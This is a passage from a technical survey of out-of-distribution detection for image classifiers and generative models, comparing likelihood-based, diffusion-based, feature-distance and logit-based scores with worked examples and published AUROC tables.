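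Layers can also pass information to each other. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the chessboard with masks that hide the whole top or bottom half of the image, so that most hidden pixels had no visible neighbours. In a three-layer flow trained on clothing, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly from the top half, as expected. The second and third layers then reproduced their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained on clothing could not infer the top of a digit from its bottom alone, but the second layer can reproduce it because the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, which the second layer then decodes. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation and suspect that it also happens with the standard masks, though the half-image masks made it visible.

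The flow's output $z$ also keeps the layout of the picture, and the edges of an unfamiliar digit are recognisable in it. In one experiment with a flow trained on faces, researchers randomly resampled the part of $z$ that corresponds to the central 10 × 10 pixels and ran the flow backwards. This added a face in the middle and left the rest of the picture nearly unchanged, even when the picture was a house number. The flow had therefore learned something about faces, but evidently too little of its likelihood depended on that knowledge.

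If guessing from neighbours and co-adaptation cause the failure, making them harder should help. Kirichenko and colleagues added a narrow layer of $l$ numbers to the networks that compute $s$ and $t$, which stops them from copying their input. With $l$ at 50 or 10, a flow trained on clothing gave clothing a much higher likelihood than digits, reversing the usual order. As $l$ shrank, the likelihood of digits fell while that of clothing stayed the same. The ranking also improved for a flow trained on faces, but house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood than faces. A mask that sends information around the four quarters of the image had similar effects on both flows.

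These experiments are good evidence about flows, but they can't fully explain the problem. PixelCNNs and VAEs also assign overly high likelihoods to images of house numbers, and they have no coupling layers, although PixelCNNs, like flows, do predict pixels from nearby ones.

Like the PixelCNN++ that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained with a penalty, a flow can learn to tell datasets apart. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 clearly separated those images from faces when the training objective also lowered the likelihood of faces. But it still assigned house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images.

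### Subtracting the generic part

If much of the likelihood reflects smoothness and other generic properties, one remedy is to estimate that part and subtract it. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) do this in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They treat an image as a background plus a semantic part, assume that the two are independent, and train a second model on images in which noise has replaced randomly chosen pixels. The score is

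$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\text{bg}}(x),$$

and a low value counts as a sign of OOD data. The assumption is that the noise destroys the objects but leaves enough of the background statistics for the second model to learn.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, subtract the size of a compressed file instead. If an ordinary image compressor such as PNG stores $x$ in $L(x)$ bits, their score is

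$$S(x) = -\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x),$$

with high values suggesting OOD data. The assumption here is that file size measures the complexity that distorts the likelihood.

Here is the second correction at work on a textured and a smooth image. The model's figures are the CIFAR-10 Glow averages from earlier, and the compressor's are invented for the example:

| Image | Model, BPD | Compressed file, BPD | Score $S$, BPD |
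|---|---|---|---|
| Textured CIFAR-10 photograph | 3.46 | 4.40 | −0.94 |
| Smooth house number | 2.39 | 2.60 | −0.21 |

By likelihood alone, the house number looks more familiar than the photograph by 1.07 BPD. After the subtraction, it looks less familiar by 0.73 BPD, or about 2,240 bits, because the model uses far fewer bits than the compressor on the kind of image it was trained on but only slightly fewer on the house number. The correction depends on the compressor, however. If the compressor had used only 3.60 BPD for the photograph, the photograph's score would have been −0.14 and the house number would again have looked more familiar.

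Both scores amount to likelihood ratios, since a file of $L(x)$ bits corresponds to a probability of about $2^{-L(x)}$. Each method therefore guesses the OOD distribution $q$. One uses training images with added noise, and the other uses whatever the compressor can store in few bits. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that neither paper explains why background and complexity affect the likelihood so much, and that their own mechanism explains this because plain areas are the easiest to predict.

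The assumptions behind each score determine which images it misses. If a familiar garment appears in front of an unfamiliar backdrop, both of Ren and colleagues' models should give the image a lower likelihood, so the ratio may barely change. That is a fault only if the operator wanted to detect unfamiliar backdrops. The compression score misses images on which the model keeps its usual margin over the compressor. CIFAR-100 photographs are likely examples, because their objects are new but their pixels relate to one another much as CIFAR-10's do.

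Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, correct the likelihood differently. They train several models and penalise disagreement among them:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

A score that combines the mean and variance of log-likelihoods across an ensemble assumes that models from different training runs agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If every flow in the ensemble predicts pixels from their neighbours, they may all assign similar likelihoods to an unfamiliar image, such as a house number. The balance between the mean and variance also depends on the unit, because switching from nats to bits multiplies the mean by 1.44 and the variance by 2.08.

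Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, list results for two of the three corrections with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The ensemble score has an AUROC of 0.760 against house numbers, but 0.476 against CIFAR-100 and 0.469 against faces. They apply the complexity correction to the likelihood of a diffusion model, where it barely changes the AUROC, from 0.545 to 0.540 against house numbers and from 0.558 to 0.552 against CIFAR-100. This is a weak test, since that likelihood did not have the strong reversal the correction was meant to undo. The CIFAR-100 results are more informative, because neither method does much better than chance there.

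### Moving from pixels to features

Another option is to keep the likelihood as the score but fit the generative model to image features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted RealNVP to the resulting 1,792 features.

| Flow trained on | OOD data | AUROC, pixels | AUROC, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
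| CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA) | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |

The gain probably comes from ImageNet's labels, which had already shaped the features around differences between objects. The flow on features therefore uses information that was not available to the flow on pixels. Lower dimension does not explain the gain, since the features have 1,792 dimensions, more than half of the pixels' 3,072.

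Järve and colleagues tested the same idea with a stronger density model and harder data. They trained a diffusion model on features from ResNet-18 classifiers that had been trained on the ID dataset, then used it to compute nearly exact likelihoods. The AUROC was 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, and 0.731 with the datasets swapped. Diffusion likelihoods in pixel space reach only 0.558 and 0.480 on these pairs in Javid and colleagues' table, so the features helped a great deal. But a detector that measures only the distance from an image's features to the nearest training features scored 0.897 on the first pair, with the same network and no density model.

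The method also performed poorly on a larger dataset. With 200 ImageNet classes as the ID data, the likelihood scored an average of 0.522 on near-OOD data, while a single Gaussian that ignores correlations between features scored 0.709. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or badly tuned for 200 classes.

The choice of features affects which shifts a detector can find. In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, Bhuyan (2026) trained separate diffusion models on features from three networks: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; and ResNet-50. CIFAR-10 was the ID data, and one OOD set contained CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and similar damage.

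| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Damaged CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density on CLIP features | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| Density on DINOv2 features | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| Density on ResNet-50 features | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All three combined | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 features | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |

DINOv2's training makes its features insensitive to image damage, so a density model fitted to those features can barely detect the damage. The 0.569 in the last column is desirable for anyone who wants to flag only semantic shifts.

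Bhuyan combines the models by converting each likelihood into a p-value, the share of held-out ID images that score lower, and then taking the smallest p-value. At a given threshold, this flags every image that any one model would flag, and Bhuyan proves that the combination is therefore at least as powerful as its best member. But it also includes every model's false alarms. Three independent tests with a 5% false alarm rate each have a combined rate of about 14%, and bringing that back to 5% means running each at about 1.7%. The stricter threshold makes each test less sensitive, which is reflected in the results. Dropping ResNet-50 slightly improves detection of SVHN and CIFAR-100, but ruins detection of damaged images.

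The last row suggests that the features matter more than the density. Counting nearest neighbours among DINOv2 features beats the combined density models on both SVHN and CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it also scores higher on CIFAR-10 (0.930 to 0.892) and SVHN (0.881 to 0.806). It scores lower on damaged images and, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, on faces (0.909 to 1.000) and narrowly on textures. DINOv2 also has an advantage unrelated to either score, because its developers trained it on a very wide range of images, presumably including many like the "unfamiliar" ones.

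### Do better density models detect better?

On CIFAR-10 features, Järve and colleagues' diffusion model averaged 0.873 on near-OOD data. A single Gaussian averaged 0.692, a mixture of Gaussians 0.629, and a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of density on each training point, 0.596. The mixture did worse than the single Gaussian in five of their six comparisons, even though it is normally the more flexible model.

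Li and colleagues, however, found cases where a model that fits the ID data worse detects OOD images better. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, to ResNet-50 features of ImageNet. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of pictures from categories outside ImageNet-1K. They then deliberately made the model worse by moving its covariance matrix in steps from the one measured on the training data towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. At each step, the likelihood of ID data fell and detection improved.

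They also trained RealNVP models of various sizes on faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models with the lowest likelihoods on faces detected these images badly. As likelihood increased, AUROC rose up to a point and then fell.

The results are compatible. The likelihood of ID data measures how well a model fits where those data lie, while the AUROC also depends on the density the model assigns to OOD images. Järve and colleagues compared very different kinds of model, some of them poor, and correcting a gross misfit can improve both numbers. Li and colleagues adjusted one property of a reasonable model. Held-out likelihood is the natural criterion for choosing among models, but someone building a detector can't rely on it to choose the best detector.

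Their last test used the Diffusion Transformer, a capable image generator trained on ImageNet. They scored images by the model's denoising error, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. This score detected the plants and animals of iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. When they added noise to texture images, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on them. So a modern generator with no coupling layers can also reconstruct unfamiliar images too well for its error to identify them as unfamiliar.

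### Diffusion-based detectors

Many diffusion-based detectors rely on exactly this kind of error. They add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and flag the image if the result differs too much from the original. Javid and colleagues show why the score can point the wrong way. Let $V_p$ be the average error that the best possible denoiser for the ID data makes on those data, and let $V_q$ be the corresponding figure for the OOD data and their own best denoiser. At a given noise level, the error of the ID denoiser on OOD data exceeds its error on ID data by

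$$\Delta = (V_q - V_p) + M, \qquad M\ge 0,$$

where $M$ is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser. This resembles the entropy identity for likelihoods. $M$ grows with the mismatch, as a detector's score should, but if the OOD images are much easier to denoise, $V_q-V_p$ is negative and can outweigh it.

A one-dimensional version of their main example shows the reversal. ID values are −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the OOD value is always 0. When the noise has a standard deviation of 3, it is hard to tell which ID value a noisy value came from, so the best denoiser outputs a value near 0. Its average squared error is 0.90 on ID data and 0.09 on OOD data. When the standard deviation is 0.5, the error is 0.07 on ID data and 0.64 on OOD data, so OOD data correctly has the higher error.

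Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, measure the denoiser's uncertainty instead of its error. Given a noisy image $x_t$, many clean images could have produced it, and their spread is the posterior covariance. A known identity ties it to the derivative of the denoiser $D$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid x_t]=\sigma_t^2\,\nabla D(x_t),$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise. EigenScore nudges the noisy image in different directions, records how much the denoised image moves, and from this estimates the few largest eigenvalues of the covariance. It adds them up over several noise levels after scaling each by its values on training images.

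In the one-dimensional example, the average posterior variance is higher for the OOD value at both noise levels, but the gap is much smaller with heavy noise (0.91 against 0.90) than with light noise (0.36 against 0.07). Shoushtari and colleagues likewise found that the eigenvalues became less informative as the noise grew.

However, their theoretical argument has a gap. They prove that the ID denoiser makes larger errors on OOD data than a denoiser built for that data would, and conclude that it makes larger errors on OOD data than on ID data. This does not follow, and the example shows that it can be false. The posterior variance can also mislead. If the OOD value is 3 instead of 0 and the noise is light, the denoiser outputs +1 with near certainty, so the variance is practically zero and the input looks more typical than real ID data. The reconstruction error, about 4, clearly identifies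 the input as OOD.

That is a good reason to combine the two signals, as Javid and colleagues do in their detector DUO. DUO adds the reconstruction error to a measure of how strongly an internal layer of the denoiser responds to small changes in the noisy image. They use an internal layer because later layers can cancel a response before it reaches the output. To choose the layer without OOD data, they take the one that best separates ID images from rotated and flipped copies. This assumes that real OOD data will disturb the same layer. DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore.

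These AUROCs come from their comparison:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.558 | 0.480 | 0.545 | 0.484 |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.944 | 0.496 |
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.810 | 0.427 |
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.986 | 0.544 |

In each heading, the ID dataset comes first. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, both newer detectors clearly improve on earlier pixel-based methods, which could barely separate it from CIFAR-100. DUO's advantage over EigenScore is mostly in other comparisons, such as those with house numbers. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, both still detect CIFAR-10 poorly, and neither reliably detects faces, which people can easily tell apart from CIFAR-100's objects.

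Some of the weakness against CIFAR-10 may be unavoidable. Both datasets contain trucks, as Bhuyan notes, and no detector can be expected to tell the two sets of trucks apart by content. But nearest neighbours among DINOv2 features reach 0.930 on the same pair, so overlap explains only part of the shortfall. The comparison slightly favours DINOv2, because the diffusion models trained only on the ID images.

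The published margins are also fragile. In Javid and colleagues' table, DUO averages 0.897 over twelve pairs of datasets and EigenScore averages 0.838. Shoushtari and colleagues reported 0.869 for EigenScore on the same pairs, which would halve the difference. For CIFAR-100 against faces, they reported 0.700, while the table gives 0.427. When they tested individual settings, the score on that pair ranged from 0.432 to 0.589, so it seems to depend heavily on tuning.

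Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* that such comparisons often confuse the effect of the score with the effects of the underlying diffusion model, the noise levels and the amount of computation. They hold these other factors fixed across detectors and propose a much simpler detector, which adds a little noise to the image, runs the denoiser once, and records the mean and standard deviation of each channel in one early and one late layer. The score is the average squared deviation of these numbers from their ID values, with each scaled by its usual variance. The detector did well enough in their benchmark, even with the late layer alone, that they conclude a few internal layers hold much of the useful signal. Restoring the image or following the whole denoising process may be unnecessary.

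The remaining score is a distance in a generative model's feature space. It ignores correlations between channels, and averaging over the image discards most information about where things are. The main benchmark uses CIFAR-100 only as OOD data, so it omits the case where CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution data, on which EigenScore and DUO perform worst.

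## Distance in a classifier's feature space

Any system that sorts inputs into classes already computes features, so a detector can use them at almost no extra cost. The standard distance score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They fit a Gaussian to the last-layer features of each class, with a separate mean for every class but one shared covariance matrix:

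$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}e(x_i),\qquad \Sigma=\frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(e(x_i)-\mu_c)(e(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top .$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$, and $N$ is the total. The OOD score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs has only two features. Cats average (0, 0) and dogs average (10, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5, with no correlation between them. The Mahalanobis distance then divides squared differences by 4 in the first feature and by 0.25 in the second.

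| Features of the new image | Ordinary distance to the nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance to cats | Squared Mahalanobis distance to dogs | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 2.25 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 9 | 34 | 9 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.1 | 25.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the features are Gaussian, about 95% of ID images score below 5.99. A detector with this threshold flags the second image but not the first, although the second is closer to a class mean by ordinary distance. It accepts the third image whatever the image shows, so an airplane that happened to produce the features (10, 0.1) would score like a typical dog.

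Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect Gaussian features. If each class is Gaussian and all classes share a covariance matrix, then the class probabilities are a softmax of linear scores, which is what a classifier's last layer computes. But class probabilities of this form do not imply Gaussian features. The joint distribution of features $e$ and labels $y$ is $p(e)\,p(y\mid e)$, and the softmax layer describes only $p(y\mid e)$. It is compatible with any $p(e)$, which is the factor that a distance detector needs.

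Real features do depart from the assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard normality test on each class's features, and it rejected the Gaussian. Their own score drops the assumption. It scales each feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image:

$$S(x)=\lVert u-u_{(k)}\rVert,\qquad u=\frac{e(x)}{\lVert e(x)\rVert}.$$

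With a CIFAR-10 classifier and $k=50$, they measured these FPR@95 values, where lower is better:

| OOD data | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Scenes (LSUN, cropped) | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% |

Nearest neighbours win on average but lose on three of the five datasets, so the average depends on which datasets the benchmark includes.

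Sun and colleagues found that nearest neighbours did poorly without scaling the feature vectors to length 1. Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* (2025) uses the same scaling for the Mahalanobis score, because the lengths of feature vectors vary in ways that the fitted Gaussians do not reproduce. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the distances to all the class means, not just the nearest, because an ID image tends to be close to one mean and much farther from the rest.

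### Combining features with logits

The logits discard some of the information in the features. In a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit. An image can differ from all the training data in those directions without any change in the classifier's confidence. A score that uses only those directions leaves out the logits' information about which class the image resembles.

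Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two sources. They find the main directions of the training features, 1,000 of them for a network with 2,048 features, and measure the length $r$ of whatever part of a new feature vector lies outside those directions. They multiply this residual by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that it averages the same as the largest logit on training images. The result serves as the logit of an extra "OOD" class, whose softmax probability is the score:

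$$\mathrm{ViM}(x)=\frac{\exp(\alpha r)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)+\exp(\alpha r)}.$$

If the logits are 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", a scaled residual of 2 gives an OOD probability of 11%, and a scaled residual of 5 gives 72%.

With BiT, a large residual network trained on ImageNet-1K, ViM averaged an AUROC of 0.909 over four OOD datasets, against 0.866 for Mahalanobis. ViM had the highest average on all six networks tested, but on the other five its lead over Mahalanobis was only between 0.002 and 0.02. With BiT, ViM did relatively poorly on iNaturalist's images of plants and animals, which had the smallest residuals of the four datasets.

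Li and colleagues tested a cruder hybrid that adds a normalised Mahalanobis score to the normalised largest softmax probability. It helped on textures, but neither it nor ViM consistently beat the simpler scores on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If the features do not distinguish ID from OOD images, the logits cannot either, because the network computes the logits from the features.

### What the classifier had no reason to learn

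Li and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, only on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they gave it dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

This happens because the training loss depends on an image only through the predicted class probabilities, and the differences between a cat's face and a dog's don't help the network tell cats from trucks. The network can discard those differences and still classify cats and trucks perfectly. If a cat and a dog produce the same features, any score computed from those features is the same for both.

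Long training can make this worse through neural collapse, which *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes. The features of each class contract towards their mean, and the means spread out at equal angles in a space with one dimension fewer than there are classes. With three classes, that space is a plane within ResNet-18's 512-dimensional feature space. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) gives this compression as the reason some detectors miss even OOD images with simple structure.

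Making classes more compact can hurt or help detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a training penalty pulling features towards their class means made detection worse. But Sun and colleagues cut the average FPR@95 of nearest neighbours from 29% to 11% by using a contrastive loss, which draws images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Tight clusters make an OOD image easier to detect only if it falls between them.

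### Networks that preserve distances

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps out-of-distribution inputs to the same features as in-distribution inputs. Test accuracy does not reveal it. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two small networks that classify a toy dataset equally well, although only one has collapsed features.

One proposed remedy is to require that distances between features reflect distances between inputs:

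$$K_L\, d(x_1,x_2)\;\le\;\lVert e(x_1)-e(x_2)\rVert\;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1,x_2).$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from having large effects. Both bounds are fairly easy to achieve in a residual network, because each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $c<1$, the block maps two inputs at distance $d$ to outputs between $(1-c)d$ and $(1+c)d$ apart. Spectral normalisation keeps $c$ small by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector.

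SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) combines this constraint with an output layer designed to become less certain far from the training features. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, keep the ordinary softmax layer. After training, they fit a Gaussian to each class's features and use the total density as the score. They compared this method, DDU, with alternatives on a CIFAR-10 classifier, again by AUROC:

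| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, ordinary network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Entropy of five networks' averaged prediction | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU roughly matches an ensemble of five networks with a fraction of the computation. It differs from the ordinary network in both training and score, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the distance constraint. On ImageNet-O, a set of images selected because they fool detectors, DDU reached only 0.594 with one residual network and 0.632 with a wider one. Softmax entropy performed at chance level with both.

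*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that these constraints reduce feature collapse, but mostly because of the residual connections, which many ordinary networks already have. The constraints improved detection on simple tasks, but in a model trained on plain handwritten digits, making it encode colour reduced its ability to detect coloured digits.

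The guarantee also weakens with depth, because the bounds multiply from block to block. With $c=0.5$, ten blocks can shrink a distance a thousandfold. And a network that turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features can at best satisfy the constraint for the relevant images, not for all inputs, because any continuous function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one maps some different points to the same point.

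*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) raises a more basic difficulty, the choice of the input distance $d$. Shifting a photograph of a striped cat sideways by a few pixels can change the pixel values more than replacing the cat's face with a dog's. A network that preserves pixel distances therefore may not preserve the difference between cats and dogs. The designer has to decide which differences between images matter, as in Le Lan and Dinh's argument about density.

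Another, weaker objection comes from *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024), which argues that a small upper bound $K_U$ encourages collapse because it concentrates the features around their mean. Dividing every feature by ten would also concentrate them, but it wouldn't change the relative distances or the Mahalanobis score.

### Too many directions

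Even if the features capture a difference, irrelevant variation may mask it in the distance. After rescaling so that every direction has variance 1, the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class mean is a sum of squares, one for each direction. For a Gaussian class with 2,048 features, this sum has a mean of 2,048 and a standard deviation of 64. If OOD images differ from the class only by a shift of three standard deviations in one direction, their average squared distance is just 9 higher.

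| Directions used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The one that differs | 0.97 |
| That one and 31 others | 0.76 |
| All 2,048 | 0.54 |

Li and colleagues looked for this effect in four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. For the Mahalanobis detector, they found the directions of greatest variation in the ID and OOD features together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. A real user would not have the OOD data needed for either step. Keeping only these directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. Choosing the number of directions by AUROC inflates this figure, but only slightly, because there were just four options.

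The directions chosen for one dataset did not transfer to others. For the smaller ViT, the best 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse.

The ViM experiments suggest one reason. On BiT, the residual alone, which ignores the 1,000 main directions, detected textures with an AUROC of 0.977 but iNaturalist with only 0.768. So textures stand out in directions where ID features vary little. ImageNet-OOD seems to be different, since Li and colleagues, in their earlier test with ResNet-50 features, detected it better when they gave these minor directions less weight. Tuning a detector for new kinds of object may therefore make it worse at detecting textures.

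Some methods try to identify the irrelevant directions from ID data alone. The relative Mahalanobis distance, for example, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, to cancel variation that all classes share. On the ViTs, neither this nor ViM detected ImageNet-OOD noticeably better than the plain Mahalanobis distance, and both did much worse than the version with chosen directions. The problem is that the best weighting of directions depends on where the OOD data lie, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma shows the same problem for densities.

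### Is the remaining error irreducible?

To measure how much of the error comes from missing information, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features and tested it on held-out images. They call this classifier an oracle because it was trained on OOD data, and they treat its remaining error, 1 minus its AUROC, as irreducible for any detector that uses the features.

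That is too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. Suppose there is a single feature, with two ID classes centred at −3 and +3 and the OOD data centred at 0, all with a standard deviation of 1. A linear score can only rank points by the feature or its negative, and both give an AUROC of 0.5. The distance to the nearest class mean uses no OOD data and gives an AUROC of about 0.93. So an ordinary detector can in principle beat the supposed limit.

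In Li and colleagues' scaling experiments, a linear classifier beat the best of six common scores on ImageNet-OOD with every network. But a nonlinear classifier trained on the same features might do better, and its error would be a fairer estimate of what the features lack.

A detector can also get around the limit by using earlier layers. A network computes each layer from the one before, so later layers can't recover information that an earlier layer has discarded. Lee and colleagues found that with a CIFAR-10 classifier, the Mahalanobis score from earlier layers often detected Tiny ImageNet and LSUN better than the score from the last layer. Against SVHN, a weighted sum of the scores from all layers raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.984.

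Lee and colleagues set the layer weights by logistic regression on validation samples. Mukhoti and colleagues object that these results relied on held-out OOD data, although Lee and colleagues also report good results when they tuned on ID data alone. With BiT, however, Wang and colleagues found that adding lower layers cut Mahalanobis's average AUROC from 0.866 to 0.56. Earlier layers keep more of the differences between images but also more irrelevant variation, and the detector still depends on an assumption about which differences matter.

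The error that Li and colleagues measured is therefore irreducible only for linear scores on one layer of one network. The last layer of their cat and truck classifier does lose information, but a network trained on more kinds of images might keep it.

### What broad pre-training adds

The best argument for feature-based detection comes from Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021). In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they took ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 labelled categories, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. The best of these models detected CIFAR-10 images by Mahalanobis distance with an AUROC of 0.96, up from the previous record of 0.85.

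Pre-training alone did not guarantee this result. A convolutional network with the same pre-training reached only 0.82. A ViT pre-trained without labels reached 0.89, while one pre-trained with labels reached 0.93 when stopped at about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Fort and colleagues then used a few known outliers to train a simple classifier on the ViT's features. With one image from each of the ten OOD classes, the AUROC rose to 0.987. The features must therefore already have captured most of the relevant differences, and ten images were enough for the classifier to learn which ones to use.

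More recent work uses pre-trained features without any further training. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that nearest-neighbour detection using DINOv2's features outperformed several other large vision models. Training DINOv2 further on ImageNet-1K made detection worse on three of four OOD datasets, as one would expect if the extra training discards features that aren't needed to tell the ID classes apart. Fort and colleagues had found further training helpful, so its effect seems to depend on the original features.

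Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, fitted one Gaussian to all the ID features of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, without using class labels. They compared three sizes of the network, by AUROC:

| DINOv3 network | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 vs SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 vs NINCO |
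|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the ImageNet classes, and the last two columns are near-OOD tests. Larger networks do much better on all the near-OOD tests, though they are slightly worse at detecting house numbers. On ImageNet-200, the average difference between this detector and a more elaborate one based on diffusion shrank from 9.3 points with the small network to 0.5 with the large one. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the features improve.

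Li and colleagues tested twelve networks on ImageNet-OOD, up to the largest DINOv2 model, ViT-G/14. The error of the linear classifier trained on OOD examples fell very slowly as networks grew, and it was still over 5% with ViT-G/14. The best ordinary detector did clearly worse than this classifier at every size, and choosing the right directions recovered much of the difference. Two detectors that use all the features can therefore agree closely, as Barkley and colleagues' do, even though irrelevant directions make both less accurate.

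Some of the gains from pre-training arise because the pre-training data includes the test categories. ImageNet-OOD's images come from ImageNet-21K, and networks pre-trained on that collection detect them far better than other networks with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-1K.

The 5% error may also include images that people would misjudge. Fort and colleagues themselves tried to pick out CIFAR-10 images from among CIFAR-100 images and estimated a human AUROC of 0.96, although they had to remember only the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A similar test on ImageNet-OOD would help to distinguish errors caused by features the network lacks from errors on images that are ambiguous to everyone.

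## Uncertainty about the label

The OOD scores that need the least computation use only a classifier's logits, so they cannot detect differences that the features fail to capture. They are also limited because training shapes the logits to choose among the known classes, and uncertainty about that choice is different from uncertainty about whether an image came from the training distribution.

### Four scores from the same logits

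Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks gives an image the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the largest softmax probability is 54.6/58.3, or 0.936. The table compares the four usual scores for this image and two others.

| Score | Formula | Logits 4, 1, 0 | Logits 1, −2, −3 | Logits 4, 4, 0 | Sign of OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $\max_k p_k$ | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.495 | low |
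| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.739 | high |
| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ | 4 | 1 | 4 | low |
| Energy | $-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$ | −4.07 | −1.07 | −4.70 | high |

The second image's logits are the first image's minus 3. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the first two scores treat these images alike, while the maximum logit and the energy do not. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, express the connection as

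$$\ln \max_k p_k = E(x) + \max_k z_k,$$

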